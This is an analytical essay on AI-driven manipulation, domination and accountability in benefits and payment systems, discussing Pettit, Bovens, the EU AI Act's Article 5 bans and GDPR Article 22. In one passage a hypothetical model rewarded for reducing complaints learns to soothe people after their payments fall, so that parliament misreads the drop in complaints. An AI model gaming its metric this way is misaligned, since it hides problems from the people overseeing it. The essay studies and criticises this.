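Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same numbers can fit an influence we deplore or one we welcome, depending on the story we attach to them. If the person came to value B at 70 through lessons that she could question and quit, she has good reason to trust her new values. She has less reason if a company changed them by prompting her whenever her resistance was lowest. Anyone who defends the steering by its outcome, her new satisfaction, therefore also has to explain the process that produced it.

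### A smoker who asks for it

A smoker tells a health app that she wants to quit and asks it to do whatever works, without telling her what it is doing. The European Commission has considered a similar chatbot that uses subliminal techniques against smoking, but this smoker has asked to be treated this way. Her request is the best defence of manipulating her. She chose the goal herself, and Yeung describes how a person might waive her right not to be deceived by giving "second order consent", agreeing beforehand to a certain kind of deception.

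The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The manipulation seems justified on balance, though an honest way of helping her would have been better. The smoker's case is easier to defend because she asked to be manipulated.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later changes her mind and tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If the assistant obeys the new request at once, the arrangement fails when she needs it. If it never obeys such requests, she can't get out of the arrangement even when she has good reasons.

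It would help if the smoker had to give a day's notice to cancel, which would give a craving time to pass but leave her in charge. She should also agree to an end date and to the kinds of method used, since "whatever works" might cover a cheerful message at a weak moment but surely not an invented scan of her lungs. These limits would answer most of the objection, which otherwise still applies to everything she didn't authorise. Accepting an app's terms of service authorises very little.

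### A person in crisis

A man tells a chatbot that he is about to kill himself. The chatbot keeps him talking about his dog, without telling him why, while the operator sends help. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can be justified when someone's life is in immediate danger and nothing else will save him. His ability to weigh his choice may also be badly impaired, so manipulating him would damage it less. These reasons outweigh the objection to manipulating him, but the operator should still try honest methods first, stop when the danger has passed and tell him afterwards what it did.

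This exception is hard to limit to emergencies once software decides who is in one. Suppose 1,000 of the million people with the benefits wallet are in crisis. A model detects 900 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everybody else, or 9,990 people. If the agency manipulated everyone the model flagged, it would manipulate about eleven people who were not in crisis for every one who was. The agency could instead openly offer a helpline to everyone flagged, which does little harm when the model is wrong.

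### Hidden steering towards a vaccine

Suppose a health agency wants more people to accept a safe and effective vaccine. Its model learns what works on each hesitant parent. Late at night, one receives stories about sick children. Another receives hints that all her friends have vaccinated their children. Every statement is true, but the parents don't know why they are getting these particular messages at these times.

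The benefits are larger than in the smoker's case because vaccination can also protect other people. But the parents never asked for this, and in an ordinary campaign the agency has time to reason with them. It could also book appointments by default and say so, pay people to attend, or ask parliament to make the vaccine compulsory. A legal requirement restricts parents more than a late-night message does, but they can challenge it in court or vote against those who passed it, which they can't do about steering they haven't noticed.

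The objection therefore still applies to an ordinary campaign, even if the vaccine works as the agency promises. In a deadly epidemic, if open methods had failed, the lives saved might outweigh the objection. The agency would then owe the public an explanation of what it had done.

### Small stakes and harmless influence

Defenders also point out that people influence each other by non-rational means all the time. An applicant wears a suit to an interview, for example, though it reveals little about what he is like on a normal day. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, counts much of the tact people use in awkward conversations as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. Buss makes a similar argument about romance.

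These examples are good evidence that non-rational influence is not always wrong. But the interviewer expects the suit and has probably worn one for the same reason, whereas the saver doesn't expect the company to track her anxiety and has no comparable way to influence the company.

A single manipulative prompt to save $5 would be a trivial wrong, but Susser and colleagues worry that manipulation will become an ordinary part of daily life. Two prompts a day add up to 730 a year, and after a year a person may have little idea which of her habits are her own. She also can't rely on her own satisfaction to warn her, because *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which most people found even the manipulative AI agents helpful.

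### Whether disclosure is enough

If the objection is that the influence is hidden, the operator could reveal it. Yeung imagines a sign at a cafeteria entrance explaining that many customers want to eat healthily but find it difficult, so the manager has put the healthier dishes where they are more likely to choose them. She accepts that this may overcome the objection, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere, but thinks it would probably make the nudge less effective. She quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens (not the Mark Bovens who defined accountability), who wrote that such techniques "work best in the dark".

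But automatic enrolment also works when people know about it, which suggests a rough test. If explaining a method to people would stop it from working, it probably depended on their not understanding it.

General notices achieve much less than the cafeteria sign. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that people who agree to the use of their data have not agreed to be deceived. Telling users that the news feed serves Facebook's commercial success would not entitle the company to use the feed to favour a political candidate. Openly announcing the favouritism might, but only for users who read and understood the notice. Susser and colleagues add that people need to know who is trying to influence them, by what methods and why. Short notices leave this out, and notices long enough to include it overwhelm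 the reader.

If a model chooses the method, the operator could have the software record and display the reason for each prompt. A user might see, for instance, that she is getting a message at 11 p.m. because she agrees more often at that hour. She could then take the timing into account or wait until morning to decide.

Even a notice like that is enough only if a person can refuse without losing anything she needs. Customers who dislike the cafeteria's methods can eat elsewhere, but a benefit recipient can't switch to another agency if she objects to the wallet's methods.

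## The case that such systems escape democratic control

Suppose the benefits agency that runs the wallet publishes its list of registered grocers, explains every prompt and has never frozen anyone's money without good reason. A recipient could hardly complain of manipulation, but she might still object that the agency could shorten the list or freeze her money whenever it wanted, and that neither she nor anyone she votes for could stop it.

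### Freedom under a kind master

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone in her position is unfree even while the agency leaves her alone. He starts from Isaiah Berlin's picture of freedom, in which a person who chooses freely faces only open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door when he likes. Even if the doorkeeper never touches a door, people pass through only because he lets them. Roman republicans said the same of a slave with a kindly master, and Pettit says it of employees whose boss may fire them at will. He calls this domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, whether or not it does.

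American colonists made this complaint about money. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on printed paper, but declared its right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit likens Parliament's attitude to that of a kindly boss who insists on being the boss. Joseph Priestley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, warned that a power to take one penny from the colonists was also a power to take their last.

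Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that domination is just the risk of interference. If the agency is very unlikely to freeze anyone's wallet, its power to do so may not seem to matter. Republican theorists reply that improving a master's character and reducing his power both lower the risk, but only reducing his power makes people freer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a slave who avoids trouble by learning to read his master's moods. This makes him safer, but it would be odd to say it makes him freer.

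Some people who share this worry do not describe it as a loss of freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares his view with that of Niko Kolodny, who objects to having another individual as one's master but does not link this closely to freedom. On either view, the recipient can object to the agency's power without showing that it has treated her badly.

Her complaint therefore differs from the one about manipulation. Pettit lists three ways of interfering with an option: removing it, penalizing it, or misleading someone about it. Only the last involves deception or manipulation. An agency that openly announces that the food supplement no longer covers coffee, for the sake of recipients' health, misleads nobody, but it still dominates recipients if it can make such changes at its own discretion.

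Pettit accepts a power to interfere when the people subject to it control it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he does not dominate her, because he holds the keys on her terms. A smoker who sets the terms on which an app may manipulate her is in a similar position. Citizens can't each set terms for a benefits agency, so Pettit wants them to share control of it equally, through elections, legal limits on officials, and challenges to decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. A recipient who loses money under a new rule could then put it down to tough luck instead of a hostile will. Accountability provides much of this control, and without it the agency has a power like the doorkeeper's.

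### Whether automation reduces domination

The philosophers Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that officials dominate people whenever they have discretion over them, and that automated systems can help by removing this discretion. A police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects has power over every passer-by, even if a court can later review what he did. A program has no will of its own, and its decisions don't depend on whether a claimant was polite. Because the wallet's benefit formula is a fixed rule, it could free a recipient from having to please a caseworker.

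One objection is that software carries out the will of whoever installed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that people still benefit, because officials have to set the rule in advance and people can plan around it. But they accept that a bank's lending algorithm may encode the bankers' interests. They think an automated system reduces domination if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it relies only on factors that everyone can accept.

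This is a good argument for published fixed rules but a weaker one for risk scores, since a recipient can't plan around a score if she doesn't know what raises it, and the agency can retrain the model or change its threshold overnight. Pettit also measures domination partly by how easily and safely someone can interfere, and software makes interference easier. Stopping 10,000 payments once took many clerks, some of whom might have objected or called a newspaper, but now it may take only one changed setting.

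Theorists disagree about whether software can dominate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) allows for domination by "agents or systems", while Pettit requires an agent, which can be a company or another organisation. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the adoption of AI already subjects users to arbitrary and unaccountable power. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, extends the charge to AI in benefits, health care and finance, and counts developers and deployers as part of the power that people face. Including them seems the most useful approach, because a benefits recipient can demand an explanation from a developer or an agency, though several things can prevent her from getting one.

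### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Bovens's account of accountability begins with an actor, who can be hard to identify when many people contribute to a decision. The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote about this "problem of many hands" in 1980 with public officials in mind, but automation also involves suppliers.

Suppose a cleaner earns $1,000 a month. The wallet pays her $900 minus half of any monthly income above $500, which normally comes to $650. Her employer pays her on 1 April and, because 1 May is a holiday, pays her next wage on 30 April. The program counts both wages in April and pays her $150, then counts none in May and pays her $900. Her April payment is $500 less than usual, and over the two months she loses $250.

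Everyone involved did their job. Her employer paid early so that she would have money for the holiday, the payroll firm reported the true dates, and the contractor coded the regulation as written. The ministry's lawyers had not considered holidays. A court or ombudsman can still demand an explanation from the agency as a whole, but the agency may be unable to explain the contractor's code unless the contract lets it inspect that code.

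Learned models also make it harder to assign responsibility. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning during use, it may behave in ways that neither could have foreseen, and blaming them then seems unfair. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. For example, a model in the wallet might start sending debt warnings to recently bereaved people because they respond quickly, though nobody asked for this or had reason to expect it. Maas adds that it is hard to hold anyone accountable when we can't tell whose decision caused the harmful output.

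Daniel Tigard replied in 2021 that technology creates no such gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new machines. Besides blaming people for an outcome, we can ask them to explain themselves and expect them to change what they do. The agency's managers may not have foreseen the messages to bereaved people, but they decided to let an unpredictable model write to a million recipients. They can explain why they did, how they tested the model and how long they took to notice the messages.

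On accountability, Tigard's argument is stronger than Matthias's, because Bovens's definition requires somebody with a duty to explain but doesn't require that person to have foreseen the harm. Matthias's argument is stronger when we want to blame an individual engineer for a particular message. But even if someone can always be made answerable, in the cleaner's case nobody had given any of the organisations the duty to answer for the whole chain.

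Veitch (2025) goes much further than Matthias and argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI is beginning to escape the law altogether. Algorithms are not legal persons, so a court can't punish them, and Veitch thinks even applying legal norms to them is a category mistake. But a dog is not a legal person either, and a court can still hold its owner liable. Similarly, an agency that stops a payment is still a public body acting under a statute, however strange its software is.

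### Secrecy

The actor's duty to explain is of little use if the actor may keep the relevant facts secret. Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* (2025), an opinion piece, describes a Swedish case in which automated school placement misallocated thousands of pupils. The local government refused to release the code, arguing that the plaintiffs had not proved they needed it. They could hardly prove that without seeing the code. The case involved school places instead of money, but the same argument would defeat a benefit recipient's challenge.

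Companies often rely on trade secrecy to keep the workings of their systems private. Zalnieriute and Bednarz observe in *AI at the Intersection of Money and Power* that governments typically fund the development of tools whose workings the law then protects as trade secrets, so taxpayers can pay for software that neither they nor their representatives may inspect.

Benefit agencies also argue that publishing the signs of fraud would help people avoid detection. They are partly right, because a fraudster who knows that a model flags anyone who changes bank accounts twice in a month will wait. But an honest recipient who switched banks to avoid a fee can't clear her name unless she knows what made her look suspicious. The agency could tell her this, or show a judge the full list of signs in private. Catching fraud also doesn't require hiding how often the model is wrong.

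Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024) that there is no democratic justification for hiding the existence of an entire system, because citizens can't debate whether it should exist if they don't know about it. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the AI systems they use, but he found that for many systems these registers lacked basic figures on accuracy or fairness.

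Explanations alone are not enough either. Maas imagines a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. They know more than before, but nothing forces him to act in their interests. Bovens would say the dictator faces no consequences.

### Policy choices made in code

A forum can't question conduct that it doesn't know about, and officials and contractors may not realise that they have made a policy choice. One such choice is the threshold above which the wallet's risk model flags a claim. Suppose that flagging 1% of the million recipients would catch 7,000 fraudulent claims and put 3,000 honest people under suspicion, while flagging 2% would catch 10,000 and put 10,000 honest people under suspicion. Moving from 1% to 2% would then catch 3,000 more fraudulent claims but put 7,000 more honest people under suspicion.

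People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about which threshold is better. A party that cares most about fraud might choose 2%, and one that cares most about wrongful suspicion might choose 1%. If a contractor's engineer picks 2% because it gives the investigators a full week's work, neither party gets to argue for its view. The minister can't explain the choice to parliament, since he doesn't know anyone made it, and voters can't punish him for it. A recipient who is suspected as a result can't call this tough luck in Pettit's sense, because the threshold was never debated.

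Bogiatzis-Gibbons would require specific legislation before a public body uses predictive technology, with some allowance for the stakes. He objects to agencies treating it as an ordinary purchase, like word-processing software. Such a law might still let officials set the threshold, but parliament would at least have a chance to ask about it.

### Steering without a decision to appeal

When a system steers people individually, a forum may have nothing to judge. Suppose the wallet's model shows a free electrician's course to 6% of men and 2% of women, because men clicked on it more often during the first month. No woman is refused, and a woman who isn't shown the course doesn't know it exists. Even if her brother mentions it, she can't tell from one missing prompt that the model treats women differently.

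An ordinary default is easier to dispute than the wallet's prompts. Every new employee under an automatic enrolment plan gets the same 3% contribution rate, so a union can argue that it should be 5%. The wallet's prompts differ from person to person and from week to week, so two recipients who compare phones can't tell which of them got the normal treatment. The pattern shows up only in the records of all one million recipients, which the agency holds.

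Appeals procedures usually begin with a decision about one person, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that the fault may lie in what an AI system does in aggregate. Each prompt in the example is harmless on its own, so to find the fault someone would have to compare the prompts sent to men with those sent to women. A right of appeal does not give a recipient the right to make that comparison.

### Private power under contract

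When a company controls people's money, a court or other oversight body may be able to question its decisions but have no standard for condemning them. Suppose a payment company's fraud model freezes the $4,000 in an online furniture seller's account. The contract lets the company suspend any account for any reason while it investigates. Unless the law sets another limit, the company has kept to the agreement, and a judge who thinks it behaved badly may have no grounds to rule against it.

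Being able to leave a company gives its customers some protection, because competition restrains firms and makes customers less dependent on any one of them. But if a company freezes a seller's $4,000, she can't take that money to a rival, and if rivals buy fraud scores from the same supplier, they may turn her away too. Pettit would say that the company dominates her if it can freeze her money at will, just as he would of a ministry with that power.

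Zalnieriute and Bednarz compare the financial industry's power over people with governments' power and describe how tools pass from one to the other. Banks had long used data to detect fraud before Australia did the same in its Robodebt welfare scheme. A government that adopts a private tool may also accept the supplier's secrecy, so that a public body that should answer to parliament cites its contract as a reason not to.

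Some companies set up their own forums, such as Meta's Oversight Board. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that the board's bylaws refer to "people" instead of customers and that Meta likened it to a supreme court. He worries that companies will use such bodies to argue that public oversight is unnecessary. A company forum may well correct individual mistakes, but voters have almost no say in it.

### Systems that influence their judges

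Accountability also requires a forum that can reach its own judgement, and software can influence the people who are supposed to judge it. Suppose the agency rewards the wallet's model for reducing complaints. The model learns to send people a cheerful message about managing on a budget immediately after their payments fall, because those who get one complain less. Complaints drop from 5,000 a month to 3,000. Parliament relies on complaints to learn about problems, so it believes the minister when he presents the drop as proof that the service has improved.

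Nobody in this example needs to have lied. The agency measured its success by a number that its own system could change.

Voters are the final judges in a democracy, and they depend on others for much of what they know. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that news algorithms can undermine self-rule by controlling the information citizens use to make decisions. A platform that ranks stories about its own regulation influences the debate over whether to regulate it. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of their institutions little by little in this way, a process they call gradual disempowerment. This argument is strong only if such systems influence people enough to matter, which is an empirical question.

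### Political choices left to experts

Fixing these failures one by one would not satisfy Bogiatzis-Gibbons, who argues that accountability procedures and technical standards usually belong to what the sociologist Ulrich Beck called subpolitics, or politics within a limited part of society, such as a profession. Data scientists, standards bodies and professional campaigners settle their disagreements by agreed methods. People without the right qualifications have little say, though they may have to live with the results. Standards are also less neutral than they look, because companies fight over who will benefit from them.

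For example, the draft of the EU's AI Act that he examined presumed that a system certified as meeting agreed standards also met the law's requirements. The people who write those standards therefore decide much of what the law demands in practice. Likewise, an auditor can check that the wallet's model wrongly flags no more than 1% of recipients, as a standard might require, without asking whether 1% is acceptable or whether the agency should score poor people for fraud at all.

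He adds that accountability comes too late for people a system has already harmed, and can miss wider changes. In Kentucky, the authorities withdrew an error-prone automated fraud detection system, but social work remained automated and less skilled.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes two levels of democratic control. The weaker one covers governments, whose use of AI would have to be public, authorised by law and supervised by a body independent of the executive. He takes the idea of a separate supervisory power from the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen, whose design Taiwan partly adopted. The stronger level also covers private systems. A national citizens' assembly would decide what AI may be used for, and further bodies would set rules for fields such as policing or social care. Their decisions would be binding. Members would hear experts who disagree and then decide which values a system should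 serve, but they would not choose accuracy measures or training data.

Pettit's work suggests an objection. He thinks it is almost certainly best to appoint, rather than elect, the people who run the courts, compile official statistics or set interest rates, because elections would tempt them to please their supporters. Leaving decisions to experts can therefore be compatible with popular control, as long as they work transparently and it is clear what the public interest requires of them. This is clear for a statistics office, because almost everybody wants accurate figures. It is less clear whether to flag 1% or 2% of recipients, because the choice helps some people at the expense of others. Bogiatzis-Gibbons's argument is persuasive for choices like this one, but much less so for how the wallet is encrypted.

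His assemblies would also have to answer to somebody. Voters can't dismiss a citizen whom a lottery selected, and Bovens distinguishes taking part in a decision from accounting for it afterwards. Bogiatzis-Gibbons admits that it is hard to say who is affected by a system and should therefore have a vote. For the wallet, those affected would include recipients and taxpayers, and probably grocers, and these groups want different things. An elected parliament could make the same choices if someone put them before it, and voters could still dismiss its members.

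### Opaque offices and software logs

Defenders of automation can reply that government offices were opaque long before they had computers. A clerk might refuse a claim because she disliked the applicant's manner and write "insufficient evidence" in the file. Nobody could prove otherwise, and she might not remember the case a week later. Zalnieriute and Bednarz, who criticize automated government, also see it more as a continuation of earlier practices than a break with them.

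Software can keep a log of every input, output and change of settings. Investigators can also rerun it, which they can't do with a clerk, so they can test it for bias more easily. To find out whether the wallet's risk model treats older people differently, for example, they could take 10,000 past claims, change only the ages and compare the scores.

Being able to check logs and old versions of the model is a strong argument against the view that software is less accountable by nature. But an agency has to decide to keep them, and it may have reasons not to. A log can also show that a claim scored 0.8 without showing why.

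The larger difficulty is getting access to the records. Courts and ombudsmen can use a log only if they have the power to make the agency hand it over and someone who can read it. In the Swedish case, the code might have shown what went wrong with the school placements, but the local government did not have to give it to the plaintiffs.

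## The case that law and public bodies can hold them to account

The plaintiffs in the Swedish school case knew which authority to hold responsible but could not see its code. People who think the law can cope with automated systems consider this typical. In their view, every system was built, bought or switched on by a person or organisation that the law recognises. Courts, ombudsmen and regulators already have authority over such organisations. When these bodies fail, they usually do so because they lack information or powers, which a parliament can give them.

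The EU's AI Act takes this approach by placing duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them. Nobody has to decide whether an algorithm can be guilty, the question that troubled Veitch. A benefits agency that uses the wallet's risk model is its deployer, even if the model changes as it learns.

How far this works depends on who can use each legal instrument, at what stage, and what they can force the operator to do.

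### Courts, ombudsmen and auditors

In judicial review, a person affected by a public body's decision asks a court whether the decision was lawful. The time limit is short, usually three months in England and Wales. The court can quash the decision and order the agency to decide again, and in urgent cases it may be able to keep her payments going until it has ruled. One claim can also end a whole system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) mention a Polish system for profiling unemployed people, which the authorities abandoned after it was found unconstitutional.

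But judges review whether a policy is lawful, and a lawful policy can still be bad. A court is unlikely to rule on whether the agency should flag 1% or 2% of recipients if the statute leaves that choice open. Going to court is also expensive, and judicial review rarely extends to private companies.

Complaining to an ombudsman is free, though the complainant usually has to go to the agency first. Ombudsmen can typically demand files and question officials, and they can criticise treatment that was lawful but unfair, but their findings are mostly just recommendations. Many can also open an investigation on their own initiative, which is useful against steering. An ombudsman could ask for the records of all the wallet's prompts and find that it rarely shows women the electrician's course, even if no woman has complained.

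Public auditors don't need a complaint to start an investigation. They choose what to examine and have a legal right to see the government's records. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that only three met all its basic requirements. But an auditor can't restore anybody's payment, and can examine a private company only in limited circumstances, such as when it handles public money.

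### Impact assessments and registers

Courts and ombudsmen mostly act after something has gone wrong, whereas an impact assessment makes the operator think about the harm beforehand. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an operator must carry out an assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. This includes extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal effects, whether the software follows fixed rules or a learned model. If the operator can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the project. But the operator writes the assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it.

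Article 27 of the AI Act also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services for most kinds of high-risk system, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong. It must then notify the regulator of the results. For the wallet, this would at least make somebody record that thousands of honest people may come under suspicion, though it would not give parliament a say in how many.

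The high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes credit scoring, but not AI used to detect financial fraud, so it probably doesn't cover the payment company's model that froze the furniture seller's $4,000.

None of these high-risk duties is in force yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation deferred them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm William Fry's note *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Until then, a benefits agency can deploy a learned risk model without the Article 27 assessment, though it still has to comply with the GDPR.

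Anyone can read an algorithm register, but agencies only have to file an entry. The AI Act will eventually require public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. An entry can alert a journalist or an auditor to a system they had never heard of, but a citizen with questions about it must take them to another forum.

### Europe's bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation

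Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices outright. Under Article 5(1)(a), which concerns manipulation, four conditions must all be met:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques that people don't consciously notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
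4. The decision causes significant harm to her, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

The European Commission holds that the ban covers systems that have learned to manipulate people, even if no human intended it. A provider can still defend itself by showing that it took proper precautions against significant harm and that the manipulation was incidental.

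Regulators should normally judge whether a system has distorted behaviour by considering the average member of the group it targets. This test suits misleading advertisements better than adaptive steering, because a prompt that works on one anxious saver at 11 p.m. may have no effect on the average user. The Commission therefore allows regulators to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

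Article 5(1)(b), on exploitation, also has four conditions. Somebody must market or use an AI system, the system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, it must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. Nobody has to prove that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that vulnerable people are less able to protect themselves. One of the Commission's examples is a system that targets older people with unnecessary insurance policies or deceptive investment schemes. Many of the wallet's recipients are poor enough that their economic situation might well count. If the wallet's prompts pushed them into ruinous loans, a case under Article 5(1)(b) would be easier to make than one under Article 5(1)(a).

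If the agency's app followed a simple written rule and sent everyone the same deceptive message, it would not count as AI, so neither ban would apply, no matter how much harm the message did.

### The chatbot that steers smokers

The Commission's guidelines discuss a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier lifestyle and away from habits such as smoking. Paragraph 134 places it outside the ban because it is not likely to cause significant harm, so the fourth condition is not met. Users may suffer some discomfort and stress while they quit, but this is temporary and unavoidable, and the long-term health benefits outweigh it.

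This implies that Article 5 doesn't prohibit beneficial manipulation. The savings app that secretly timed its prompts and left its user with an extra $1,200 would probably fall outside the ban, and so would the health agency that sent hesitant parents late-night stories about sick children. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the Act requires outcome harm and doesn't punish process harm by itself.

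The Commission explains the ban's purpose in quite different terms, referring to protecting autonomy and preventing AI from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", which is close to Renzo's complaint about manipulators. But the requirement of significant harm is in the Act itself, so a regulator who agreed with Renzo could not ignore it.

There are sensible reasons for the requirement. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission thinks such severe bans should be interpreted narrowly. A regulator with few staff should also pursue a system that ruins pensioners before one that gets people to exercise. Legislators leave many wrongs unpunished, so beneficial manipulation may still wrong people even though they didn't ban it.

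Still, somebody has to judge whether the benefits outweigh the discomfort, and in practice the operator will do so first. That judgment is easy for smoking, since hardly anyone disputes that quitting is healthier, but much harder when a system changes what people value.

The guidelines also weigh consent inconsistently. They accept subliminal language teaching if it is transparent and users freely agree to it, and subliminal techniques in treating a mental illness if the patient or her legal representative explicitly consents. The smoking example doesn't mention consent. Under the ban, the smoker who asked an app to do whatever works is in the same position as one who never asked.

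Other laws can still apply. EU consumer law bans unfair commercial practices that are likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase or contract they would not otherwise have made, and it doesn't require significant harm. The savings company might have to defend its timing under that law. A benefits agency isn't selling anything, so if it secretly steers people for their own good, the limits come mainly from data protection law, which requires it to use personal data fairly and openly, and from ordinary administrative law.

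### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) bans certain kinds of social scoring and has three conditions:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
3. The score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

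This ban covers much more financial control than the other two because it doesn't require significant harm. The European Commission counts singling someone out for extra fraud inspections as unfavourable treatment. Its examples of banned practices include a welfare agency estimating the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or from behaviour on social media. A human check doesn't exempt the agency if the AI's score plays a sufficiently important role in the decision. When a regulator investigates, the provider and the deployer must show that their scoring is legitimate.

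However, an agency may use lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit, so much depends on which contexts count as related. If the wallet's risk model used purchases to find people who resell goods bought with the food supplement, that would seem closely connected to the benefit. If the model raised a woman's fraud score because she shopped at midnight, the agency would struggle to explain what her shopping hours had to do with her entitlement.

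### Enforcement of Article 5 so far

The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but accounts differ on when authorities could enforce them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026. The dates probably differ because the rules on fines took effect in 2025 and the regulators' powers to investigate took effect a year later.

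The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said in early 2026 that nobody had announced any regulatory action under Article 5. Member states had to name their authorities and contact points by August 2025, but according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the official list of contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026. That May, the European Commission reported that countries were still choosing their authorities and had little practical experience of the bans.

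The first inspections have since taken place. In September 2026, Denmark's regulator announced that it had completed its first checks for banned practices, in telemarketing among other sectors (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. These concerned the safety, training data and copyright compliance of general-purpose models and were not Article 5 cases (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Regulators appear to have issued no fines for manipulation, exploitation or social scoring so far. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the Commission's reading of the conditions.

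Anyone affected can complain to a regulator but may have trouble finding the right one. Under Ireland's draft law, for example, the central bank would be responsible for banned practices in the financial services it regulates, the media regulator for certain practices on online platforms, and the data protection authority for certain others. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can also go directly to court to enforce the bans on sexual imagery that apply from 2 December 2026. A regulator may be unable to fine a public body, because each member state decides whether its own authorities can be fined.

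Older laws have produced more results. In July 2026 Italy's data protection authority ruled against the American company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* explains that the company has no office in the EU, but the GDPR covers it because it offers its service to people there. Among other failings, the company had kept its privacy notice in English for more than a year after launching in Italian. The case supports the claim that existing forums can reach a company even on another continent, though the ruling came 20 months after the investigation began.

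### Automated decisions and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It applies to public bodies and private companies, whether their systems use fixed rules or learned models. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. If the operator relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her state her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

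This could help the furniture seller more than her contract does. If she trades under her own name in the EU and software alone froze her $4,000, she can insist that somebody at the payment company look at her case, though that person may only confirm what the software decided.

Recipients of the wallet may get less protection. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect people's rights, but Article 22 doesn't require those measures to include human intervention. A government can therefore let its own agency make decisions by software with weaker guarantees than a private company would have to offer.

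The word "solely" seemed to leave a gap for companies that only produce scores. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), a lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders took the decisions. The lender could not have explained the calculation either, because it had never seen it.

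In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection when one company makes the decision and another knows the reasons for it. The ruling addresses one version of the problem of many hands by giving a duty to the organisation that holds the information. If a supplier sold the wallet's fraud scores to the agency, and the agency stopped payments whenever a score was high, the supplier would also have to answer for the scores. If the agency used them only to choose which files an official should examine properly, it would have a good argument that Article 22 didn't apply.

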